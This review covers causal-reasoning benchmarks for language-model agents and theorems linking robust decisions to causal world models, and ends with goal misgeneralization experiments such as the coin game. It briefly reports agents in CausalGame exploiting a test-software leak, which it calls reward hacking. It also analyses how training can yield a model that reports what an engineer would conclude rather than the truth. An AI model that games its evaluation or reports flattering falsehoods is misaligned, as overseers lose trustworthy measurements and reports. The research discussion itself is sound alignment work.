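Who chose the tests also affected how well people did. In the conjunctive version, 69% of the adults who ran their own experiments identified the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched someone else's tests. A third group proposed tests but saw the results of another person's, and only 12% succeeded. Planning an experiment evidently helps little without seeing its result. The low score may also reflect confusion, because these participants had to keep their own plans apart from unrelated evidence. The models always chose their own tests, so the study cannot show whether they benefit from doing so.

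### Recovering a graph from a few rows

In September 2026, Deb and colleagues set a harder problem, in which the agent must recover a whole causal graph. It receives a table of observations on four to seven unnamed variables, sets variables one at a time within a tight budget, and submits its graph. The classical baseline runs the PC algorithm, then picks the variable with the most undirected links and sets it to 3 above its mean. It uses the resulting shifts in that variable's neighbors to decide which way the arrows point.

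| Method | Directed precision | Directed recall | Directed F1 | SHD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC with interventions | 66.9% | 32.8% | 42.7% | 4.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.0% | 29.6% | 31.7% | 7.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.3% | 19.3% | 22.9% | 9.27 |
| Random graph | 35.0% | 25.0% | 23.6% | 8.18 |

GPT-5.4 did no better on F1 than a random graph, which scores higher when the true graphs are dense, as they are here. Suppose six of the ten pairs among five variables have an arrow, and a random graph has five arrows. On average, three of these fall on linked pairs and half of those point the right way, so 1.5 arrows are correct. Precision is then 0.30, recall 0.25 and F1 0.27. If only three pairs had an arrow, the same random graph would average 0.75 correct arrows and an F1 of 0.19. In general, if a share ρ of the pairs have an arrow, a random graph with arrows between half of the pairs scores about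 ρ/(1 + 2ρ). Deb and colleagues found the same formula by fitting their measurements.

By this reasoning, random arrows should be right about 29% of the time across the benchmark, not 35%. Counting an empty graph as perfectly precise would explain the difference. It would also inflate the precision of cautious methods, including PC.

The samples are tiny, and each intervention adds only 10 to 25 rows. With 15 rows of observations, PC's independence test can detect only correlations above about 0.51, so PC deletes many real links. On the two levels with 15 rows, Sonnet beat the classical method 36.9% to 30.7% and 31.9% to 15.2%, but these differences are uncertain because each level has only eight problems.

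Interventions raised PC's F1 from 13.6% to 42.7%, while Sonnet scored 36.1% without them and 31.7% with them. Sonnet therefore seems to have had trouble using experimental results as well as choosing experiments. Arithmetic was probably part of the problem, because the models had to read raw tables of numbers and could not write code. When given ready-made correlation and independence tests, the models ran more tests, intervened less and left more links undirected, and their scores did not improve.

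### A correct prediction from part of a graph

*CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores agents' predictions and causal graphs separately. The agents work in a simulated laboratory, where a hidden SCM determines the resonance frequency of crystals and their other properties, such as temperature and conductivity. An agent sees some earlier measurements, runs experiments on one crystal, and then predicts the frequency of a second crystal, whose other properties it can see. At every step, it also writes down its current causal graph and its equation for the frequency.

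On graphs with six variables, GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting predicted 92% of the frequencies correctly from 20 records and no experiments, but its directed F1 over all the arrows was only 0.47. Yang and colleagues cite this gap as evidence that a model can predict well without recovering the mechanism.

The detailed scores show that the prediction did not require the missing arrows. The agent's precision was 1.00 and its recall 0.32, so it proposed no false arrows but left out about two thirds of the true ones. Its F1 was 1.00 for both the arrows into frequency and their coefficients, which means it had found every direct cause of the frequency and the exact weight of each.

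Suppose the frequency is 20 + 2 × temperature + conductivity, and the second crystal has a temperature of 30 and a conductivity of 40. The frequency is then 120, whether temperature affects conductivity, conductivity affects temperature, or neither affects the other. The extra arrow between temperature and conductivity matters only for questions such as what would happen if someone heated the crystal by ten degrees. The frequency would rise to 140 if conductivity stayed the same, but to 150 if each degree also raised conductivity by one.

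The agent thus had a correct model of one part of the system, and it didn't need to learn the rest for the prediction task. With 5 records and 20 interventions, its F1 rose to 0.80 while its accuracy was 80%. The experiments mainly helped it learn the arrows that the prediction didn't depend on.

The runs with interventions but no earlier records are more puzzling. On four-variable graphs, GPT-5.2 predicted every frequency correctly after up to three interventions, but its F1 was only about 0.32, both for all the arrows and for the arrows into frequency. It is hard to see how mostly wrong equations could give correct predictions every time. The scores would look much like this if the scoring program had found a usable written hypothesis in only a third of the runs. These scores therefore weakly support Yang and colleagues' conclusion that agents do poorly with interventions alone.

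### Drones that come back

*CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) gives agents misleading initial evidence. The agents design drones by assigning a defense value to each of seven components, but they can see damage records only for drones that survived earlier missions. In one group of scenarios, a working antenna gives off signals that help the enemy find the drone, so many survivors have broken antennas. A designer who takes this damage as a sign of weakness will reinforce the antenna and lose more drones.

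The agent can test designs on 200 drones in up to ten batches before it submits a final design. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest average survival rate of the 30 models, at 68.0%. The best possible designs achieve 78% to 85%, depending on the scenario. Leaving the starting design unchanged gives 49%, and choosing random values gives 52%. Language models graded the agents' final reports and gave credit for causal reasoning in only 5% to 7% of sessions.

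The distance from the best possible designs overstates the agents' failure, because finding those designs requires full knowledge of the SCM. If an agent divides its 200 drones into ten batches of 20, the measured survival rate for a design with a true rate of 70% will typically be off by about ten percentage points in a single batch, so even an ideal experimenter would have difficulty telling a good design from a very good one.

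Noise of this size may also explain some apparently poor decisions. In about 10% of sessions in the antenna scenarios, an agent tried a suitably weak antenna but submitted a much stronger one. In one session, Opus 4.5 did this after a design with a weak antenna had achieved 70% survival. But noise does not explain the failure to search in 74% of these sessions, where the agent tried at most two values for at least one component.

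Misleading records lowered average survival, which rose from 63.8% to 72.5% when the researchers gave agents a balanced sample of drones instead of only survivors. The low marks for explanation are weaker evidence, since the graders agreed only moderately on causal reasoning and the rubric required intermediate steps and testable predictions. Still, an agent that understood the antenna's effect should usually have been able to state it.

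Some agents also exploited a leak in the test software that revealed information about the hidden scenario, a simple case of reward hacking. The leak raised their survival rates substantially until the researchers closed it. The main results come from the corrected version.

### Repairing a failing system

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), released in October, tests whether an agent can find the cause of a problem and fix it. Its main suite, ACED-REPAIR, simulates production systems whose output has dropped. Each system has about 25 controls and 26 measurable signals. The agent can run 15 experiments, each on a fresh batch of 400 units, and set any combination of controls each time. It can also write code to analyze the data.

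One world is a greenhouse in which irrigation runs at about 12 pulses a day, far below the ideal of 25.6. The shortfall acts through two hidden stages, preventing plants from absorbing micronutrients and damaging their leaves. Three treatments reduce the damage without removing its cause, and three other controls lower the yield above a certain dose. Canopy temperature and soil moisture correlate with yield, but only because both depend on when the crop was planted, which the agent cannot see. Raising irrigation to 25.6 pulses a day increases the typical weekly yield from about 690 to 1,040 grams per square meter.

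The generator assigns causal roles to the controls at random, so knowing about greenhouses does not reveal which control matters. Each world has one of nine causal structures. The last three columns give the percentage of worlds in which the model recommended a working fix.

| Structure | Why correlations mislead | What a fix requires | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
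| Confounded chain | A confounded signal looks like a cause | Change the setting upstream | 53 | 61 | 61 |
| Selection | The records cover a filtered set of units | Compare experiments, not records | 58 | 56 | 50 |
| Confounded reversal | The correlation has the wrong sign | Move the control the other way | 38 | 56 | 39 |
| Instrument only | The cause is hidden | Find the one setting that affects it | 65 | 83 | 61 |
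| Surrogate trap | One control changes only the reported outcome | Ignore that control | 72 | 78 | 72 |
| Dose window | The effect peaks at a middle dose | Test doses on both sides | 37 | 72 | 61 |
| Competing causes | Each cause explains part of the loss | Fix both | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Synergy pair | Two controls work mainly together | Combine them | 3 | 61 | 50 |
| Hidden subtype | A treatment helps some units and harms others | Treat by subgroup and fix a second cause | 0 | 6 | 0 |

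Opus's figures come from all 540 test worlds, while those for the two OpenAI models are averages of three runs on 54 worlds. The smaller set has only six worlds per structure, so Astra's 6% means one success in 18 attempts.

A fix counts as working if it achieves at least 90% of the improvement from the best fix that the developers' search found. To pass a world, the agent must also give a largely correct causal account, which includes identifying a signal that marks the hidden cause and identifying the signals that only correlate with the outcome. Astra passed 43% of the worlds, Sol 32% and Opus 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models stayed below 4%.

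A simple script fixed 51% of the 54 worlds, compared with 53% for Astra, the best agent. The script takes one batch of measurements, ranks the controls by their correlation with the outcome, tests the top three in both directions, and then searches for the best dose of one or two of them.

The script uses correlation only to decide what to test, so its success is consistent with the principle that correlation isn't causation. But it shows that an agent can fix about half the worlds by competent trial and error, without a sophisticated causal model. Astra's advantage is in the worlds where trial and error is not enough. The script fixed no worlds with competing causes or hidden subtypes, though Astra rarely fixed them either. The script also cannot explain a mechanism well. Unlike the agents, it has a perfect memory of its data.

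### Why the two suites rank models differently

The second suite, ACED-QUERY, gives the agent a specific question to answer. For example, the agent may have to choose an intervention that speeds up detection of a disorder without causing more false alarms. It has four turns to request data and answer. The suite's main score covers both these decisions and tasks that require listing all the causes or effects of a variable.

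With an agent design that separates planning, analysis and interpretation, Opus 5.5 scored 94%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 90%, Sol 47% and Astra 41%. Their order on ACED-REPAIR was nearly the reverse. Gemini can evidently answer a well-specified causal question but rarely succeeds at an open-ended investigation.

The low scores of the OpenAI models are probably weaker evidence of their causal reasoning ability. Astra scored 45% on a larger set of similar tasks when it had no data, and 77% with a simpler agent design that could run code. The interface also favored Anthropic's models. The program that interprets requests accepted 94% of requests from Claude agents but 79% from other agents, and each rejected request used up one of the four turns. The suites differ in other ways besides whether the agent has to choose what to investigate, so the change in ranking does not measure that skill alone.

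### Inference, search, memory and early stopping

The simulator can evaluate every combination of settings an agent tries, so Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues could trace how far each repair got. In the table, a lever is a control that acts on the cause of the problem. The figures are percentages of the 54 worlds in each model's first run.

| Model | Tested a lever by itself | Also in the helpful direction | Ran a working fix | Recommended a working fix | Also explained it |
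|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94 | 89 | 50 | 50 | 41 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91 | 87 | 44 | 50 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 17 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 67 | 59 | 15 | 15 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | 54 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

Astra and Sol nearly always tested a lever that mattered. They usually failed afterwards because they did not find the right dose or add a second control, which looks like a failure of search. Opus more often failed to test a lever by itself or tried it only in the wrong direction, which can happen when an agent trusts a confounded correlation. It also lost more than half of its working fixes by explaining them incorrectly, so its causal inference was weaker than its fix rate suggests. Across all models, an agent that had run a working fix recommended it 95% of the time.

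These milestones show where an investigation ended but not why, as Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues acknowledge. Changing one condition at a time gives better evidence of the reasons. Normally, the agent sees only its latest result and its own notes, although it can reanalyze earlier data with code. When the researchers supplied the full conversation history, Astra's pass rate rose from 41% in its first run to 56%, and Qwen3.8-27B's rose from 4% to 19%, so memory had limited both models. Sol's pass rate did not change, but its scores are noisy. In three runs under the normal conditions, it passed 43%, 22% and 31% of the same worlds. Opus benefited more from being allowed more experiments. Its pass rate was 30% instead of 17% when it could run 30 of them.

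Yang and colleagues tested the choice of experiments more directly by giving GPT-5-mini a well-designed series of interventions. On four-variable graphs, its prediction accuracy rose from 48% to 90%, which shows that the model could use good evidence it had failed to collect itself. But the better evidence did not improve its account of the rest of the system, and its F1 score over all the arrows fell slightly, from 0.79 to 0.73.

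They also found that agents often stopped too early. GPT-5-mini left about half of its intervention budget unused whether it succeeded or failed, but in failed runs its final equations often contradicted measurements it had already made. Adding a step in which the agent checked its hypothesis against its own data raised accuracy from 48% to 60%. That is only six more correct predictions across 50 graphs, but the check required no new experiments.

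Stopping early may also explain some of the failures in ACED worlds with two causes. In three hidden-subtype worlds, Opus wrote exactly the right subgroup policy but left out the fix for the other cause. It made the harder causal inference, which was deciding which units to treat, but failed because it did not go on to look for the second cause.

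## Theorems linking robust behaviour to causal models

A thermostat keeps a room warm without any causal model of the room. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, imagines connecting its output to an air conditioner instead of a heater. As the room cools, the thermostat signals for more heat, which makes the room even colder. A controller that kept working however its surroundings were rewired would have to track what each device does. Since 2024, several theorems have made this idea precise. The benchmarks so far test whether a system can produce a graph, an effect or a repair, whereas the theorems assume that an agent makes good decisions under changed conditions and derive what it must have learned to do so.

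### The claim

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that makes one decision, perhaps after seeing part of its environment, and then receives a payoff, or utility. The environment can shift through local interventions, each of which changes a variable by a rule that ignores all the other variables, such as setting it to a constant, adding 5 to it or flipping it from on to off. A mixture applies one of several such interventions at random, with stated probabilities. The agent learns which mixture is in force and then chooses a policy. Its regret is the gap between its expected payoff and the best possible expected payoff.

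Suppose an observer knows the payoff rule and sees the agent's policies under all mixtures of local interventions. If the agent's regret is always zero, then in almost every environment (in the sense used by the Causal Hierarchy Theorem) the observer can reconstruct the causal graph, and all its probabilities, over every variable that affects the utility directly or indirectly. One exception is an environment where a variable changes how widely the payoff varies but not its average, because the variable then never changes the best decision. If regret can be as high as δ, the reconstructed probabilities contain errors that grow in proportion to δ when δ is small, and the observer may miss weak arrows but will not add false ones.

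Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies under all these shifts, for any utility that depends on the same variables.

### Finding an arrow from a change of mind

The proof relies on the point where the agent's best decision changes. Suppose there are two lights, red and blue, which the agent cannot see. It can stay out and gain nothing, or play. Playing gains 2 if blue is on and loses 2 if it is off, and gains another 1 if red is on and loses 1 if it is off. Red is on half the time and affects blue, which is on 75% of the time when red is on and 25% of the time when red is off. Someone who only watched the lights could not distinguish this from a world in which blue affects red equally strongly.

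The observer wants to know p, the probability that blue is on after someone switches red on.

1. Announce that red will be on. Playing now pays 1 + 2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 1 on average. The agent plays, which reveals only that 4p − 1 is positive.
2. Find an intervention that makes the other decision best. With both lights switched off, playing loses 3.
3. Mix the two. With probability q red goes on, and otherwise both lights go off. Playing pays q(4p − 1) − 3(1 − q).
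4. Raise q from 0 to 1 and note where the agent starts to play. An optimal agent flips at q = 0.6. Both decisions are equally good there, so 0.6(4p − 1) = 1.2 and p = 0.75.

The same procedure with red switched off gives 0.25, so red affects blue. Switching blue leaves red at 50%, so there is no arrow back. The flips differ between the two worlds that observation could not separate:

| Intervention mixed with "both off" | Flip if red affects blue | Flip if blue affects red |
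|---|---|---|
| Red on | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Blue on | 0.60 | 0.55 |

For larger graphs, Richens and Everitt fix every variable except one, so that the remaining variable depends only on its direct causes. They start with the variables that directly determine the utility and work backwards.

An agent with a regret of up to 0.1 could flip anywhere between 0.58 and 0.62, which puts p between 0.71 and 0.79. Halving the regret roughly halves that range. With a regret of up to 1, the observer can conclude only that blue's probability is at least 0.44 with red on and at most 0.56 with red off. These ranges overlap, so the observer can no longer establish the arrow.

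### How much the assumptions carry

The theorem assumes that the decision does not affect the environment variables that determine the payoff. This assumption holds for a program that labels X-rays, since the label does not change the patient. It excludes most robots and game-playing agents, and the repair agents in ACED, whose settings change the system they are repairing. Richens and Everitt say the assumption mainly simplifies the proof. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, report that in 2025 Ceriscioli and Mohan partly extended the theorem to decisions that do affect these variables.

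Richens and Everitt assume that the agent is told what has shifted, although deployed systems seldom are. They argue that this assumption only makes the task easier. An agent that performs well without being told could do equally well by ignoring the information, so any knowledge required for the easier task is also required for the harder one. This argument holds for what the agent must know, but an agent with an accurate model could still fail because it misunderstood what it was told. Failure alone therefore doesn't show that the agent lacks an accurate model.

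The range of shifts is the most demanding assumption. A yes-or-no variable has four local interventions, counting the one that leaves it alone, so ten such variables allow more than a million combinations, before counting mixtures of them. The agent must do well under all of them, including changes to variables it never observes and the loss of some of its usual inputs. No test has shown that a real system does. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer shifts would still reveal part of the graph. The observer also needs the agent's exact policies. Levine lists as an open problem how many trials an observer would need if each showed only one action.

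The observer must also know the utility. Suppose the observer of the two lights wrongly believed that red was worth 2 and blue 1. From the flips at 0.60, the observer would conclude that blue affects red and that red does not affect blue, the reverse of the truth. In this game the observer could discover the mistake by switching red on and blue off, because the two payoff rules would lead to opposite decisions. Without that test, the observer could not tell whether their view of the agent's goal was correct. Levine notes that, without further assumptions, the same behavior is compatible with many combinations of goal and model.

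The theorem also does not make causal discovery easier for the agent. Richens and Everitt give the example of a classifier trained on records of features and labels, where the labels cause the features. If a training method reliably produces classifiers that adapt to shifts in either, its data and assumptions must be enough to identify the causal direction. Records alone are usually not enough. A player trained only on records of the two lights could learn to handle every announcement only by luck, or with an assumption about which light affects the other.

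### Extracting a model and reasoning with one

An agent could play the light game perfectly by storing a list of flip points and looking up the announced mixture. An observer could work out from the list that red affects blue, even though the agent never calculated the probability that blue is on and could not state it if asked. The theorem applies to this agent as much as to one that draws a graph and reasons from it.

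Richens and Everitt call a robust policy "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, meaning that anyone who has the policy can answer the same causal questions as someone who has the model. Their title and their slogan that competence requires understanding suggest a stronger claim. Levine notes that the theorem does not show how the agent represents the model, or whether it does at all.

A lookup table becomes impractical as the number of variables grows, so a system that handled a million combinations of shifts would probably have learned something more compact. This efficiency argument is reasonable, but it is not part of the proof. Examining a system's internal activity provides better evidence. Richens and Everitt cite a 2022 experiment on a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board in the network's internal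 activity, and when they altered it, the predicted moves changed to match. This shows that the network used the representation, which its behavior alone could not have established.

In ACED, Claude Opus 5.5 incorrectly explained many of its repairs that worked, but an agent's skill at choosing settings can contain causal information that the agent fails to put into words.

### Long-term goals and short-sighted agents

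A second theorem covers agents whose actions do change the world. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, assume an environment with finitely many states and fixed probabilities of moving between them. The agent can see every state, and each state can be reached from any other. The agent is given a goal, such as reaching one state and then another. The goal's depth, n, is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The failure rate δ limits how far the agent can fall short of the best achievable success rate, so at δ = 0.9 it succeeds at least a tenth as often as an ideal agent.

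An observer can extract the probabilities by giving the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. For instance, the agent must press a lever 100 times, and its first action commits it to making the door open either at most 30 times or more than 30 times. A competent agent picks the likelier outcome. As the observer varies the threshold, the agent's choice switches near the expected number of openings, which gives an estimate of the probability that one press opens the door.

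If the true probability of a transition is P, the theorem bounds the error of the extracted value by

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.3, depth 101 and a failure rate of 10%, the error is at most about 0.07. At a failure rate of 90%, this bound rises to about 0.20 at the same depth, but falls to about 0.02 at depth 10,001. So an agent that usually fails at very long tasks can still carry accurate information about each step. In experiments, Richens and colleagues also recovered accurate models from agents that badly violated the competence assumption.

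The result does not apply to agents that care only about the next step. To open a door with one press, an agent only has to know which of two levers is more likely to work. It makes the same choice whether the chances are 51% and 49% or 99% and 1%, so the choice does not reveal the probabilities. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect behavior on such immediate goals is not enough to usefully narrow down the transition probabilities. Long goals reveal more because they make the agent compare a probability with many thresholds.

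This theorem also assumes that the experimenter supplies the goal. An agent that secretly pursued a different goal would violate the competence assumption, so the guarantee would no longer apply.

### Weaker competence and a single reward

Requiring good performance on every goal is unrealistic. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires only low average regret over a specified set of tests, and allows agents that choose at random or see only part of their environment. He calls such results selection theorems, because requiring good performance selects for certain internal structure. In his proof, he treats each prediction as a bet between two outcomes and works out how often the agent can bet wrongly while keeping its average regret low.

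Suppose the agent's success rate on a bet falls 10% short of the best possible. If the odds are 75 to 25, it can choose the wrong side at most 15% of the time. If they are 55 to 45, it can do so up to 55% of the time, because each wrong choice lowers its expected success rate only slightly. An agent that performs well on average must therefore get clear distinctions right, but an observer can infer little about how it handles close ones. Under partial observability, the agent must also remember enough to tell apart past situations that call for clearly different bets. The theorem does not require it to learn distinctions that the tests leave out.

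Nayebi also places these models on the second level of Pearl's hierarchy, the level of interventions, if choosing an action amounts to an intervention. The extracted probabilities then do not generally determine the answers to counterfactual questions. They also may not show which variables within a single state affect which others. For example, a laboratory agent might know how heating a crystal changes its next state, but this may not be enough to determine whether temperature affects conductivity or conductivity affects temperature.

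Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, ask what an observer can learn about an agent's environment if the agent is optimal for just one reward. They consider the goals of Richens and colleagues unnatural and use ordinary reward maximization instead. With n states and m actions, there are mⁿ policies that pick one fixed action in each state. If every possible environment is initially equally likely, each policy is optimal in an equal share of them, because swapping the labels of two actions turns an environment where one policy is optimal into one where another is. Learning which policy is optimal therefore provides exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment.

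With ten states and two actions, that is 10 bits, enough to rule out all but one in 1,024 of the possible environments by volume. But such an environment has 180 independent transition probabilities, and ten yes-or-no answers leave most of them undetermined. The result holds for any reward that differs between at least two states, provided the observer knows which reward it is. It does not yet cover agents that have memory, act at random or fall short of the optimum. Comparison with the earlier theorems suggests that agents need detailed knowledge of the world mainly when they must handle a wide range of goals or shifts, since perfect performance at one task requires only a little.

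### Training that fits two goals

Friedl and colleagues, who include Richens and Everitt, point out that the 2024 theorem fixes the agent's utility in advance. Training does not fix it, which is why goal misgeneralization can occur. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) had studied how well past behavior predicts an agent's decisions in new environments, assuming that a world model guides the agent. According to Friedl and colleagues, that analysis allowed the agent's goal to differ from the intended one only if the two were still correlated after the shift to a new environment.

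They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if both goals have the same optimal policies under every training condition. In the light game, for example, the developers want an agent for which blue is worth 2 and red 1. They train it on announcements that switch a single light on or off, or set both lights the same way. An agent for which red is worth 2 and blue 1 makes the same decisions in all these cases. When someone switches red on and blue off, this second agent plays, expecting to gain 1, and loses 1 by the developers' measure. Training on mixtures would have exposed the difference, because the optimal decision changes at a different point for each goal.

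Their general result has a short proof, which starts with an agent that pursues the wrong goal competently in all conditions. Under training conditions, its decisions are also optimal for the intended goal, so a training method that accepts any optimal agent may produce it. Outside training, it still competently pursues the wrong goal, as the agent in the coin game did.

Friedl and colleagues apply this to eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report honestly what it believes about facts its developers cannot check. In one of their examples, a model learns from an engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. If every training label is right, "report whether the code is correct" and "report what the engineer would conclude" earn the same reward. The two policies give different answers on code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to find. If the training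 labels contain predictable mistakes, the second policy earns more reward, and a fully competent agent will follow it.

"Impossibility" in the title means that correct labels cannot guarantee the good agent. Training may produce either one, and the theorem gives no probability for the bad one. It assumes a training method that does not favor any one of several equally competent agents, whereas real training probably favors some solutions over others, in ways that nobody can yet predict well. Developers could also gather more varied training cases or base feedback on the system's internal workings, since the theorem covers only feedback on behavior.

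The theorems constrain an agent's beliefs about the world more than its goals. Both light players need to know that red affects blue, and both code judges need to understand code. A false belief about a relevant cause tends to hurt performance whatever the agent's goal, so training has many chances to correct it. A wrong goal doesn't hurt performance until the agent meets a situation where the right goal would lead to different actions, and by then the agent may be very good at pursuing the wrong one. This is a difference of degree, because training can also leave beliefs untested. Friedl and colleagues also treat the extracted causal model as the agent's own beliefs, which the 2024 proof supports only if "belief" means no more than a pattern in behavior.

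### What a failed benchmark implies

If competence under every shift guarantees that a causal model can be extracted from an agent, then an agent without such a model must do badly under some shift. It does not follow that a system which draws the wrong graph on a benchmark cannot be robust.

A system that draws a wrong causal graph may still make decisions from which an accurate model could be extracted. The error may come from the explanation, the format or the length of the reasoning. GPT-5.5, for example, did much better on CLadder's counterfactual questions with reasoning turned on. A wrong graph is also evidence against robustness only if the graph is meant to describe the environment in which robustness matters. A model that fails a puzzle about variables A to E may still correctly identify which settings affect a greenhouse. When the data do not identify the graph, even an ideal reasoner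 can draw the wrong one.

Even if the model really is missing an arrow, the theorem guarantees only that a case with high regret exists, not that anyone will encounter it. Suppose a player of the light game believes that red has no effect on blue. When the experimenter mixes "red on" with "both off", the player starts to play at q = 0.75 instead of 0.60. It still decides correctly in 85% of the possible mixtures. Its regret is 0.75 at worst but averages only 0.06 over all mixtures.

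Benchmarks that score decisions provide more direct evidence. When an ACED agent recommends a poor repair, its regret in that world is observed directly rather than inferred from a theorem. The theorem does not imply that such an agent lacks a causal model, since agents also fail because of insufficient memory or search. GPT-6 Astra passed more worlds when it could see its full history, so at least some of its failures were not caused by ignorance of how causation works.

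## Experiments in which agents learn the wrong goal

Friedl and colleagues define an ambiguity in which two goals require the same actions throughout training, and it also appears in simple experiments. A closely related problem appears in imitation learning, where a system learns to copy an expert's recorded actions and normally sees no reward.

### A light that predicts braking

As an illustration, *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One sees the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. It learns to brake when the light is on, and it drives badly. The other sees the same images with the dashboard masked out, learns to brake for pedestrians, and drives well.

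The faulty rule fits the recordings closely. Suppose the driver brakes once in every 200 frames and holds the brake for 20 frames. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only in the frame where braking starts and the frame just after it ends, so it matches the driver in 99% of frames. On the road, a car that follows this rule never brakes, because the light comes on only after braking has begun.

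*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) describes the hazard on the road as a hidden common cause of the brake light and the driver's braking. The hazard made the driver brake a moment ago, which turned on the light, and it makes the driver keep braking now. Once the network is driving, its own actions control the light, so the light is no longer evidence of a hazard.

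To test this, de Haan and colleagues used five simulated tasks, including a car that has to climb a hill, a hopping robot and the video game Pong. One learner received the normal observations. Another also received the expert's previous action, which appeared in the video games as a small number on the screen. Both learned to predict the expert's actions almost perfectly on recordings they had not seen. But the learner with the extra information needed many more demonstrations to perform the tasks as well as the first, or never matched it. In Pong, it played worse even though it predicted the expert's actions more accurately.

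They also cite another group's results from a realistic driving game, where the extra information was the car's recent path:

| Input to the network | Prediction error on unseen recordings | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overhead view and recent path | 0.83 | 145 | 2.9 | 6.5 |
| Overhead view only | 0.99 | 269 | 1.3 | 3.4 |

The collision counts varied widely, so they are weaker evidence than the distances. Still, choosing between these networks by prediction error would have meant picking the one that drove worse.

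### Testing which features matter

The remedy that de Haan and colleagues propose treats the choice of features as a causal discovery problem:

1. Train one network with an on-off switch for each feature of the observation, and flip the switches at random during training. With n features, the network learns a policy for each of the 2ⁿ possible sets of causes.
2. Pick a setting of the switches, let that policy act, and record its total reward. Alternatively, ask the expert what to do in the situations where the policies disagree most.
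3. Estimate from the results how much each switch helps, try promising settings more often, and repeat.

In the hill and hopping robot tasks, a few dozen trial runs were enough to close most of the gap and identify the true causes. Trial runs also worked on Pong, but expert queries failed on the video games. The method needs features that separate causes from irrelevant information. When the researchers scrambled the hill task's features so that each one combined several quantities, the reward fell from −137 to −145 with trial runs and from −140 to −165 with expert queries.

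The researchers also tried analyzing the recordings for causal structure before any trial runs. This helped a little at the start of the hill task and hardly at all elsewhere. Nearly all the improvement therefore came from new evidence, including rewards that an imitation learner doesn't normally get. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) avoids both rewards and expert queries by changing the system's starting state.

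Some researchers don't accept the causal diagnosis and instead blame covariate shift, meaning that the learner's own actions take it into situations that are rare in the recordings. The two accounts are compatible, since relying on the light does no harm until the learner starts driving. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) concludes that, under either name, the problem remains unsolved and each known case has needed its own fix. It adds a case from robotics in which a network learns corrections to another controller's actions. The correct output is the human operator's action minus the controller's action, and the controller's action is also an input. The network can therefore get part of the answer by copying that input, and more data won't remove the shortcut.

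### A coin in the wrong place

The rewards used to train a reinforcement learning agent may not determine which goal it should pursue. In the coin game of Langosco and colleagues, the agent earned 10 points for touching a coin, which always lay beside the wall at the right-hand end, and no points for anything else. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses this experiment to explain goal misgeneralization.

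When the researchers then placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at collecting coins in new places, and more randomness helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* reports a similar result from a repeat of the experiment. Placing the coin anywhere in the last fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find coins throughout the level.

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes, so both groups also measured how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. In the original experiment, agents trained only with the coin at the end did somewhat better than this baseline. In the replication, making the coin invisible hardly changed the agent's score.

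### The causal graph of the coin game

Two causal graphs fit the training levels:

- **Coin graph:** reaches the end ← agent's moves → touches the coin → reward
- **End graph:** touches the coin ← agent's moves → reaches the end → reward

The coin's position also affects whether the agent touches it. In training that position never varied, so the agent touched the coin exactly when it reached the end. The graphs make different predictions only after someone moves the coin:

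| What happens | Reward under the coin graph | Reward under the end graph |
|---|---|---|
| Coin at the end, agent gets there | 10 | 10 |
| Coin at the end, agent dies on the way | 0 | 0 |
| Coin halfway, agent touches it and stops | 10 | 0 |
| Coin halfway, agent misses it and reaches the end | 0 | 10 |

As with the chain and the fork, a million more training levels would fit both graphs equally well. The agent experiments by choosing its own moves, but those moves change both candidate causes together. Separating them requires moving the coin, which the agent can't do. The PC algorithm would delete both links to the reward, which is even worse than returning an undirected link, because the reward is independent of the coin when the end is held fixed, and of the end when the coin is held fixed.

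An ideal reasoner could choose between these two graphs after seeing a single level with the coin halfway through. If 2% of levels have such a coin, a sample of 100 levels has about an 87% chance of containing at least one.

When the training data fit more than one goal equally well, something other than the data determines which one an agent learns. The coin agent had two parts, and they learned different goals. The part that estimated future reward learned to value being at the end wall, while the part that chose moves learned to go right. The estimates were highest beside the wall whether or not a coin was there, but when Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got that far.

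The same researchers trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it followed color over shape. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found that shape usually mattered more than color in its mazes. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross, and tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. When they gave each object a single score, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often for 90% of held-out pairs. The agents thus had fairly consistent preferences, although they had never had to choose between two objects during training. Their preferences also depended on their training history. Agents retrained on a new object still valued features of the old one, and reversing the order of training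 could change what they ended up pursuing.

### Finding the rare levels that matter

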